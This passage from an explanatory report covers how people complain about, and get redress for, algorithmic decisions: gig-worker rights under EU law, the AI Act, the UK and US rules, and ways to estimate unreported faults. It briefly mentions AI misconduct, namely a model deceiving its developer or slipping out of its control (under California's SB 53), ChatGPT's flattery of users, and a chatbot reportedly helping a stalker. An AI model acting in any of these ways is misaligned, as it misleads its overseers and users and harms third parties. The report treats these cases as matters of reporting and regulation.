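The duty to rectify also applies only if the decision infringed Kadri's rights, and a platform might argue that an honest mistake about her location didn't. Kadri could answer that the closure broke her contract, or that the platform had used inaccurate data about her, which the GDPR forbids. If the platform can't rectify the decision, it must offer compensation. She would probably claim the pay she lost before getting her account back under Article 18, which guarantees compensation for breaches of the directive.

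### When the platform must change the system

Reopening Kadri's account would not fix the location rule, so Article 11(3) also covers future decisions. If a decision has infringed someone's rights, the platform must "in any event" take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, including, if appropriate, changing the software or no longer using it. In most of the disputes over Uber's and Deliveroo's software, the workers had no such right to demand a change that would protect others.

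| Article | What the platform must do | By when | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10(5) | Have a human decide | Before restricting the account | One decision |
| 11(1) | Give written reasons | The day the decision takes effect | One decision |
| 11(2) | Answer a request for review | Two weeks from the request | One decision |
| 11(3) | Rectify the decision, or compensate if it can't | Two weeks from the decision | One decision |
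| 11(3) | Prevent similar decisions | No date given | The system |
| 10(1) | Evaluate the effects of its decisions | At least every two years | Many decisions |
| 10(3) | Act on the infringements or high risk of discrimination it finds | No date given | The system |

The duties with firm deadlines mostly concern one person's case. A platform could meet all of them and still delay repairing the rule, and the words "if appropriate" allow it to retrain its reviewers instead. Data protection authorities enforce these articles, but an authority would have to learn that the platform was still using the rule before it could act. It could then fine the platform up to the GDPR's higher limit, which is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

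The evaluation every two years is the best opportunity to find out how many of a platform's decisions were wrong. The platform must involve workers' representatives and send them information on the results, which couriers and authorities can also request. The directive does not prescribe a method, but checking a random sample of decisions would be far more useful than reviewing only those that were appealed. If a platform closed 5,000 accounts and careful reviewers found that 14 of a random 200 closures were mistakes, it could estimate that about 350 were wrongful, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 570. Representatives could ask for such a sample, but the directive does not let them require one.

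Self-employed couriers have a weaker position in the evaluation. The workers' representatives who take part in it represent employees. Article 15 lets an organisation that represents only self-employed couriers see information on the results, but does not mention taking part. The right to bring in an expert, whom the platform pays for if it has more than 250 workers in the country, also belongs to employees' representatives.

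Other articles would make it easier to combine complaints. Platforms must:

- provide a private channel through which workers can contact each other and their representatives, and must not monitor it (Article 20);
- send a worker's data, including ratings and reviews, directly to a third party if she asks (Article 9(6)), which could save an organisation like Worker Info Exchange much of the work of collecting files;
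- tell representatives how many people work through the platform, grouped by how active they are (Article 17).

The headcount would help a union judge whether 70 complaints is a lot, but the union would still not know how many accounts the platform had closed.

If a case goes to court, judges must be able to order the platform to disclose confidential evidence, with measures to protect it. The directive also forbids retaliation. If a courier loses her account after complaining and presents facts that suggest a connection, the platform must prove that it had another reason.

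Article 11 does not apply to "business users", and this exclusion could remove much of the protection. The term comes from the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation and means people who sell goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. A platform might argue that self-employed drivers are business users. Uber would find this harder to argue than most platforms, because the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that one of its services was transport and not merely a way of connecting drivers with passengers. The 2019 regulation gives business users their own right to reasons and an internal complaint procedure. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* notes that the Commission now wants to repeal that regulation, so lawmakers would need to make sure that these drivers still have at least one of the two procedures.

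### After the missed deadline

Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026) identifies them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. A count published on the eve of the deadline had listed three states, without Lithuania. About ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of the directive.

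Germany was much further behind. Simet and Bacciarelli write that it was one of eight countries that had not published a draft law. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the upper house of parliament had recently called on the government to produce one. The paper covers food delivery through subcontractors, where a rider may not know whether to complain to the firm that employs her or to the platform whose app directs her work. Article 3 of the directive requires states to give such riders the same protection as people who contract with the platform directly.

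The delay matters because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. A platform that operates in both Estonia and Latvia may have to answer a courier in Tallinn within two weeks but have no such duty to one in Riga. The courier in Riga keeps her GDPR rights, including access to her data, and Latvian courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. In principle she could sue the state for losses caused by its delay, but few people who have just lost their income will do so.

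Couriers in countries that are late to adopt the law might still benefit indirectly. If a complaint in Estonia leads a platform to fix a faulty rule in software it uses everywhere, the fix could also protect couriers in Riga. But platforms can vary their settings by place, as Foodinho did with the weights in its score.

On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can also take them to the Court of Justice. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the Court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. Such fines put pressure on governments, but the workers don't receive the money. Stawiska reports that unions also fear some countries will use the new laws to weaken existing protection.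 Article 26 forbids states from using the directive to justify this.

### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies well beyond platform work. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The complainant does not have to be the person harmed, so a union could file one complaint about a system that affects thousands of its members. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling or a remedy.

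Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. High-risk uses include managing workers, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions made partly by a human. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it doesn't require anyone to correct the decision.

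Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. In *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, criticises the package for weakening the Act before key safeguards fully applied.

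Articles 85 and 86 are outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, so on a literal reading both have applied since August 2026. In practice they may achieve little before the end of 2027. The postponed chapter contains the test for which systems count as high-risk, and a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. A complaint under Article 85 must also concern a rule that already applies to the company. A worker could complain today about software that infers her emotions at work, which the Act has banned in most cases since February 2025, but not yet about a dismissal system that lacks the human oversight the Act will require.

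### The proposed limits on access requests

While these laws add duties, the Commission's Digital Omnibus would limit access requests made for purposes other than data protection. Turki reports that the Commission estimates the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers many changes to EU digital law, so it does not show how much abusive requests cost. The Commission did no impact assessment, which might have shown this.

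Employers have good reason to complain about some access requests. A dismissed manager can ask for every email that mentions him, mainly so that the cost of finding and redacting them pushes the company into a better settlement. Germany's employers' federation, BDA (2026), argues that companies can't tell which requests they may lawfully refuse, and that the Commission's own examples of abuse are too general. It wants the law to list typical cases of abuse. A precise list would be less dangerous for workers than a vague test, provided that it did not count gathering evidence for a dispute as abuse.

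A test of motive is hard to apply because a company cannot know what someone intends, as an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) points out. People could say that their purpose was data protection, so the test might stop only those who were honest about wanting to check their pay. Companies that wanted to delay could dispute everyone's motives. The two purposes are also often the same. A driver who checks whether Uber recorded her trips correctly is exercising a data protection right, even if she uses the answer to claim unpaid wages.

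The Commission also wants people to specify what information they are requesting. This would be reasonable for the manager's emails, but a rider cannot specify a record she doesn't know exists, such as the second score that inspectors found at Foodinho.

Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed rules to four past cases, including those of the Uber and Ola drivers. According to Turki, they concluded that the drivers would have had more trouble getting their data, and might have had to make narrower requests or hire lawyers to fight refusals. This is a legal prediction by an institute that supports workers, and a court might read the new wording more generously. The concern is still well founded, because the proposal would strengthen the abuse argument that Uber lost in Amsterdam in 2021.

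Other workers' organisations have objected. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, opposes restricting what it considers the central right in data protection. In the ETUC's *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley*, deputy head Isabelle Schömann rejects the economic case for the proposals, saying that none of them "will strengthen competitiveness".

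The outcome is still open. An early draft by the member states appeared to drop the Commission's changes to Article 22 on automated decisions, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains that negotiations on the final text must wait until the European Parliament settles its own position.

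If the limits become law, platform workers in countries that have adopted the directive can still use their rights to reasons and to portable data, which come from a separate law and apply regardless of why they ask. A warehouse worker or a refused borrower would have no such alternative.

### Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, a person who makes an access request is entitled only to what the organisation can find through a "reasonable and proportionate" search. Parliament backdated this limit to 1 January 2024. An organisation can also pause the reply deadline while it waits for clarification that it reasonably needs.

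The argument for the limit is that organisations should not have to search every mailbox for a stray mention of someone's name. British courts had already taken a similar view, so the practical change may be small. A platform would struggle to argue that looking up a driver's trips in its own database is disproportionate, but it could more easily refuse to search for messages where staff discussed her. The Act contains no test of motive like the one the Commission proposes. An earlier bill would have let organisations refuse "vexatious" requests, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

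Workers lose more from the Act's rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to let software alone make significant decisions on most legal grounds, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Previously they could do so only under the exceptions in Article 22. People can still demand human intervention and contest the result. But a courier can use these rights only after the software has closed her account, whereas the EU directive requires a person to decide first.

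Since 19 June 2026, the Act has also required organisations to give people a way to complain about the use of their data, such as an online form. Organisations must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days and tell the person the outcome without undue delay. Ministers can make regulations requiring organisations to report how many complaints they receive. These counts could help the regulator notice a sudden rise in complaints after a company changed its software, if the regulator also knew how many people the software affected.

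### Reporting AI incidents in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers of the most advanced AI models and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident". A report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the event counts as such an incident.

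That term is very narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from a developer losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. A driver whose account was wrongly closed can't use the channel, and neither could most of the people who complained about ChatGPT's flattery in 2025. Members of the public will seldom see the events the term does cover. A company's staff are more likely to, and SB 53 separately protects some of them as whistle-blowers.

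Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot combine them to look for patterns. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year.

Americans can complain to their state attorney general about everyday harms from AI systems, as they can about any product. These offices can investigate and sue, as several have done over ChatGPT, but a general complaint form may not record which AI system was involved or what it decided. Colorado could do better for ride-hailing, because its labour agency is due to receive regular figures on driver deactivations and appeals. If the agency also invited drivers to report wrongful deactivations, it could compare the number of reports with the number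 of accounts each company had deactivated.

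## Which faults and which people reports miss

Colorado's figures will include ride-hailing drivers who lose their accounts, but not a driver who keeps her account while the software offers the best trips to others. She is also unlikely to complain, because she cannot see the trips she missed.

### Jobs and rankings that people never see

Facebook users also cannot report job adverts they were wrongly not shown if they do not know the adverts exist. In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness reported that women made up 79 per cent of the audience for adverts for pre-school jobs, according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. Adverts for mechanics went mostly to men. A man who would have applied for the pre-school job but never saw the advert would not have known to complain.

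Global Witness found the pattern through experiments in six countries. The experiments led to four complaints by Dutch and French rights groups, the broadcaster KVIA reports. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, had indirectly discriminated by gender, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*. Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and the Institute said the company must change it. The experiments did not depend on jobseekers noticing the problem. They measured who saw an advert, but not how many people missed a job because they weren't shown one.

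Operators can also look for such patterns themselves. The company behind the Dutch dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users, who could have known only that they got few matches. In 2023 the same Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze must prevent the discrimination (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

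A freelancer on an online marketplace such as Taskrabbit or Upwork may see invitations from clients dwindle to nothing over months. The marketplace may have ranked her lower in searches, but demand may also have fallen, or clients may want something else. Wang (2026) points out in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* that the freelancer sees the same empty calendar in each case and has no single decision to challenge. Wang proposes keeping records that link each change in a worker's ranking to a date, a type of job and the work available at the time.

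Nobody knows how often workers lack bookings because of a platform's rankings. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* reports that more than 40 per cent of 3,830 online workers in 15 EU countries were under intrusive algorithmic control. But the survey used a convenience sample and did not measure how changes in ranking affect income.

A low number of complaints can therefore be weak evidence that a system has few faults. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify candidates. In two years the city received two complaints, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and found that applicants often do not know that AI is screening them (notice reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

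Inspection revealed much more. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. But inspectors need to know what to look for. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because its reviews were inaccurate. Checking published audits also misses employers who publish nothing. To catch them, inspectors could visit randomly selected firms and ask what software they use.

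### Faults that please the people who see them

A person who gains from an error has little reason to report it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care hours under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut substantially, while some received more. Anyone who received extra hours by mistake would probably have kept quiet.

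Correcting only the errors people complain about can make a system less accurate. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people and wrongly approves another 100. Only the people it refused complain, so it loosens the rule. Wrong refusals fall to 40, but wrong approvals rise to 250. Complaints drop sharply while total errors rise from 200 to 290. The office may still prefer this result, since refusing someone rent money is usually worse than overpaying them, but it should know that wrong approvals have risen. It could find this out by checking a random sample of approvals as well as refusals.

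Sometimes the user is satisfied and someone else is harmed, as with the woman who says ChatGPT helped her former boyfriend stalk her. In 2023, female students at Westfield High School in New Jersey were reportedly targeted with AI-generated nude images. Whoever made the images had no reason to complain about the software. School officials suggested that the images had been deleted, but the harm to the girls continued. After a long campaign, survivors of such abuse and public-interest groups won a federal law, the Take It Down Act. A reporting form open to people who do not use the product would be much quicker, if victims can find out which product was used.

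### People who keep quiet

Other faults go unreported even though they are obvious to the people affected. For *Country Report Austria* (2025), Geyer, Bilitza and Danaj offered platform workers help with access requests, and met food delivery riders at a regular social evening. At least 16 riders sent requests, but several others declined, some because they feared that the platform would dismiss or punish them. One rider said that most couriers are migrants with only about three job options, and that a dismissal would "shut the door on one of them". Couriers who speak little German have fewer alternatives, so losing an account harms them more.

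Taxi drivers were even more reluctant. The researchers advertised on Facebook, posted in drivers' groups with thousands of members and invited 37 people from an earlier survey, but only one driver came. They then messaged 122 more, and one showed interest but soon stopped replying.

Some drivers did not care about their data, and one called the process "tedious". Others feared that platforms would send them fewer orders. One had stopped driving for Bolt but stayed silent in case they wanted to return. Another said that some drivers officially work 20 to 30 hours a week but drive 50 to 60, and do not want records that prove it.

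Declining to request data is different from failing to report a fault, and Geyer and colleagues do not describe any platform punishing a worker for a request. But fear can silence people even when unfounded, and it also affects who comes forward. Several of the riders who shared their data had already left the platform, so their records may describe software that has since changed.

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Of these, 65 feared deactivation and 40 had experienced it. Almost all of the 40 struggled to understand how to appeal. Their appeals usually went through the app or to call-centre staff with little authority to reverse a decision, so workers have good reason to doubt that complaining will help. Time is also an obstacle for people who earn little, and the median pay in the survey was $5.12 an hour after expenses.

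Nearly half of the deactivated workers said the platform eventually cleared them, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign of a high error rate. The respondents were not a random sample, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. But some of the workers the platform never cleared may also have been innocent.

Unions can protect members from retaliation by complaining for them, if the complaint does not have to identify anyone. The Italian unions that sued Deliveroo challenged a rule, so they did not have to name a rider who had lost work. But a union has to name a driver to get her account reopened or to request her data. She then needs legal protection, such as the Platform Work Directive provides.

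Neither the Austrian nor the Texan researchers tested whether legal protection makes workers more willing to report. Riders' turnout at a familiar event suggests that a trusted organisation helps. But taxi drivers also have more to lose, because they have invested in cars and licences and expect to stay in the job longer.

### Estimating silence from repeat reports

Nobody can directly count the reports that people did not make, but when several people can report the same problem, repeat reports show how readily they do so. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) used this idea to study residents' requests to New York City's parks department about street trees.

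Suppose residents report 40 fallen branches in each of two districts. The districts may have the same number of fallen branches, or one may have more branches and residents who are less likely to report them. The city cannot tell which from the counts alone. But once someone reports a branch, the city knows it exists and can count how many other people report it.

The method assumes that reports of an existing problem arrive independently at a steady average rate, λ. The average time between the start of a problem and its first report is then 1 ÷ λ. The simplest estimate of λ is:

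λ = number of repeat reports ÷ total days of observation after the first reports

The researchers observe each problem from its first report until the city inspects or repairs the tree, or for a fixed period such as 100 days. They have to choose the end point carefully, because if they always stopped just before the second report, they would never count repeats.

The table applies the formula to the two invented districts. It also uses e^(−λ*T*), the model's probability that nobody reports a problem lasting *T* days.

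| | District A | District B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems reported | 40 | 40 |
| Days of observation | 400 | 400 |
| Repeat reports | 80 | 20 |
| Reports per problem per day (λ) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for the first report | 5 days | 20 days |
| Never reported, if each problem lasts 20 days | 2% | 37% |
| Estimated number of problems | 41 | 63 |

District B has about half as many problems again as District A, although both reported 40.

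Liu and colleagues had data on 223,416 requests from mid-2017 to mid-2020, and removed repeat reports by the same person. They estimated these average delays before the first report:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Damage involving roots, sewers or pavements | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

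Smaller areas differed even more, and some reported problems three times as fast as others. Reporting was generally faster in areas that were richer, whiter and more densely populated, and that had more graduates. Raw counts would have been a poor guide to reporting speed, because areas that reported quickly had, if anything, slightly fewer reported problems per tree.

The researchers checked their method on storm damage, since they knew roughly when it had occurred. However, many problems drew no second report, so the researchers had to add a separate term to the model. The exact delays therefore depend on modelling choices, but the twofold gap between the boroughs is probably more reliable. In response to the study, the parks department was considering proactive inspections in areas where people report problems slowly.

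The method works only for problems that several people can encounter separately. Liu and colleagues give bed bugs in a flat as an example of a private problem it does not easily handle, and a deactivation is private in the same way. The method might work for a shared fault, such as the crash that interrupted Foodinho's face checks, if someone recorded which reports concerned the same crash. But couriers who discuss the crash in a group chat are no longer reporting independently.

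To detect private faults, an investigator has to survey a random sample of everyone affected or check a random sample of decisions. Appeal figures can't replace this sampling because they leave the error rate among unappealed decisions almost unknown.

### Evidence that workers cannot obtain or share

Some people are willing to report a fault but lack the documents to prove it or have signed a nondisclosure agreement. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) describe helping five workers in Kenya and Nigeria make access requests to their former employers, Teleperformance and Sama. Both companies supply technology firms with staff, including content moderators, who review harmful posts.

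The workers relied on the GDPR because Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has an office in the Netherlands. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, but supplied some data when the workers insisted. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link and offered payslips through a website that two workers could no longer log in to.

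Three workers eventually received their contracts, one received an appointment letter and one received neither. The job titles in these documents described the work poorly. Teleperformance had hired one worker as a "Swahili customer representative" and said the job would only involve translation, but the worker ended up moderating content. Without an accurate title, a worker may struggle to show that the job involved traumatic material.

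The two Sama workers also received copies of their confidentiality agreements, which covered information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. According to Tighanimine and colleagues, this prevented workers from disclosing their own hours, tasks and performance standards, which they would need to discuss to organise a union. On the same reading, a moderator who noticed that a platform's filter kept missing hate speech in Swahili could not tell a journalist. The duty lasted for five years after the job ended, and Sama could ask a court to order a worker to stop talking.

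Five workers are too few to show how common such clauses are. They had already spoken publicly about their work, so the agreements had not silenced them completely. Workers silenced by such an agreement would be unlikely to join the study.

Workers who wait until they feel safe requesting their data may find that the company has deleted it. One worker said that raising concerns could put a contract renewal at risk, and Sama once renewed a worker's contract for a single week. Workers are therefore safer requesting data after they leave. But Teleperformance told one former worker that it had deleted performance reviews, attendance records and system logs. It does this once someone has been out of its systems for more than 12 or 20 months.

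The workers sent follow-up requests with help from the union and a data protection specialist, but only one worker received more information. An inspector who can demand the records directly would be more effective. Legislators could also exempt reports to unions and regulators from confidentiality agreements, though the study did not test whether this would lead more people to speak.

### How organisations resist complaints

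Even a well-documented complaint can fail if the organisation fights it. Pi and colleagues found 87 possible cases in an incident database, earlier research and the press, and kept 43 in which people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' or professional groups, and regulators. The researchers sorted the organisations' responses into six types.

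| Response | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answers |
| Denying or playing down harm | A vice-president of NEDA, a US eating disorder organisation, accused a user of inventing a complaint about its chatbot |
| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that people had to complete its internal appeals before going to court over their home care |
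| Defending the system | The UK prime minister called the algorithm behind the 2020 A-level exam grades "robust" |
| Withholding information | Idaho called the formula for its Medicaid budgets a trade secret |
| Delaying or conceding little | Arkansas made exceptions for individual claimants but resisted changing the algorithm |

Several of these defences failed. NEDA acknowledged the problem once the evidence became public, and the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected the state's argument about internal appeals. But complainants have to spend time and money answering even a weak defence, and a public accusation of lying may discourage the next person from reporting.

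Some challenges led to compensation for individuals, changes to the system or wider reforms, while others achieved almost nothing. Pi and colleagues identify five factors that influenced the outcome: how clear the harm and its cause were, how much support and publicity the challengers had, what a change would cost the organisation, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how the challengers framed the problem. Organisations settled four cases within a year, including those about NEDA's chatbot and the A-level grades. In all four, people could see the harm and its source, and the organisation had a cheap alternative.

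The Idaho case has lasted 14 years. When the state refused to reveal its formula, the claimants argued instead that the state had given them no fair chance to contest cuts to their care. This won them a settlement in 2017 that required a new system, but Idaho had not fully introduced it by 2026. The case supports the researchers' recommendations to argue about fair procedure when the technical details are secret and to keep pressing for change after a victory.

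The study does not show how often organisations resist. Its database search used words such as "lawsuit" and "protest", so it would rarely have found companies that quietly corrected a mistake or people who gave up after one email. The researchers also identified the five factors after they knew how most of the cases had turned out. Testing the factors on new cases would show whether they predict success.

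### Complaints that nobody adds up

An organisation can resolve every complaint and still miss a pattern across them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk, among others, in a Dutch municipality. The researchers chose Avola from the municipality's public register of the algorithms it uses. Avola applies the legal rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. The researchers worked with eight people from the municipality, an ombudsman's office and civil society groups.

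The municipality passes each complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. In its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, the municipality noted that it did not track error metrics. It answered a question about errors by saying they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", but nobody can know that errors are marginal without counting them. Residents could not read this answer in the register, which said only that an assessment existed.

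De Troya and colleagues think the municipality may handle complaints one by one and never combine them. They did not confirm this, and they found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated fundamental rights. Their method comes from safety engineering and identifies ways a system could fail, not failures that have happened.

Suppose Avola miscalculates the income of parents who share custody, and 60 of them complain to 20 different caseworkers. Each caseworker corrects about three decisions, and none sees a pattern. If the office recorded which rule led to each disputed refusal, a monthly count could reveal the pattern.

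New York's parks department offers some evidence that such records are practical. It logs repeat reports of the same problem to help set priorities, and Liu and colleagues later used these logs to measure under-reporting. The Dutch office would also need to recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody disputed, because some parents will not realise when the calculation is wrong.

### Reports that point to the wrong fault

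People can be right that something harmed them and wrong about the cause. If Uber's account is accurate, Pa Edrissa Manjang blamed face recognition software for a rejection that human reviewers had made. A freelancer may blame her ranking for a loss of orders when demand for what she sells has fallen. Investigators should treat such reports as evidence of harm and use the organisation's records to find the cause.

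Coordinated reports can make a problem look more common or urgent than it is. New York's parks department gives higher priority to problems with more reports. Thirty neighbours who agree to report one diseased tree could therefore push it ahead of a more dangerous tree that a single passer-by noticed. Removing repeat reports by the same person, as Liu and colleagues did, stops one caller from inflating the count, but does not stop thirty callers from doing so together. Coordinated reports can also mislead statistical tests that assume reports are independent.

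Checking a random sample of the neighbours' reports would show whether the tree is diseased, and inspecting trees elsewhere would show whether this one is unusually dangerous. Organised reports may also make up for earlier under-reporting, for example when a union urges frightened members to come forward.

Many complaints concern decisions that are correct but unwelcome. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 benefit applications, 50 of them wrongly, and people wrongly refused are six times as likely to complain as those correctly refused. About three quarters of the complaints would still concern correct refusals.

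| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | All refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Share who complain | 60% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Complaints | 30 | 95 | 125 |

Complaints are worth reading carefully even though just over three-quarters of them are about correct decisions. The other 24 per cent reveal an error, compared with 5 per cent of refusals chosen at random, so a reviewer who reads complaints finds errors almost five times as fast. She still needs a random sample to estimate the error rate among all refusals and to look for whatever went wrong for the 20 people who did not complain.

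Before closing the other 95 complaints, she should also check whether the rule itself is lawful. Deliveroo's software may have counted every striking rider's absence correctly, but the company was not allowed to penalise riders for striking.
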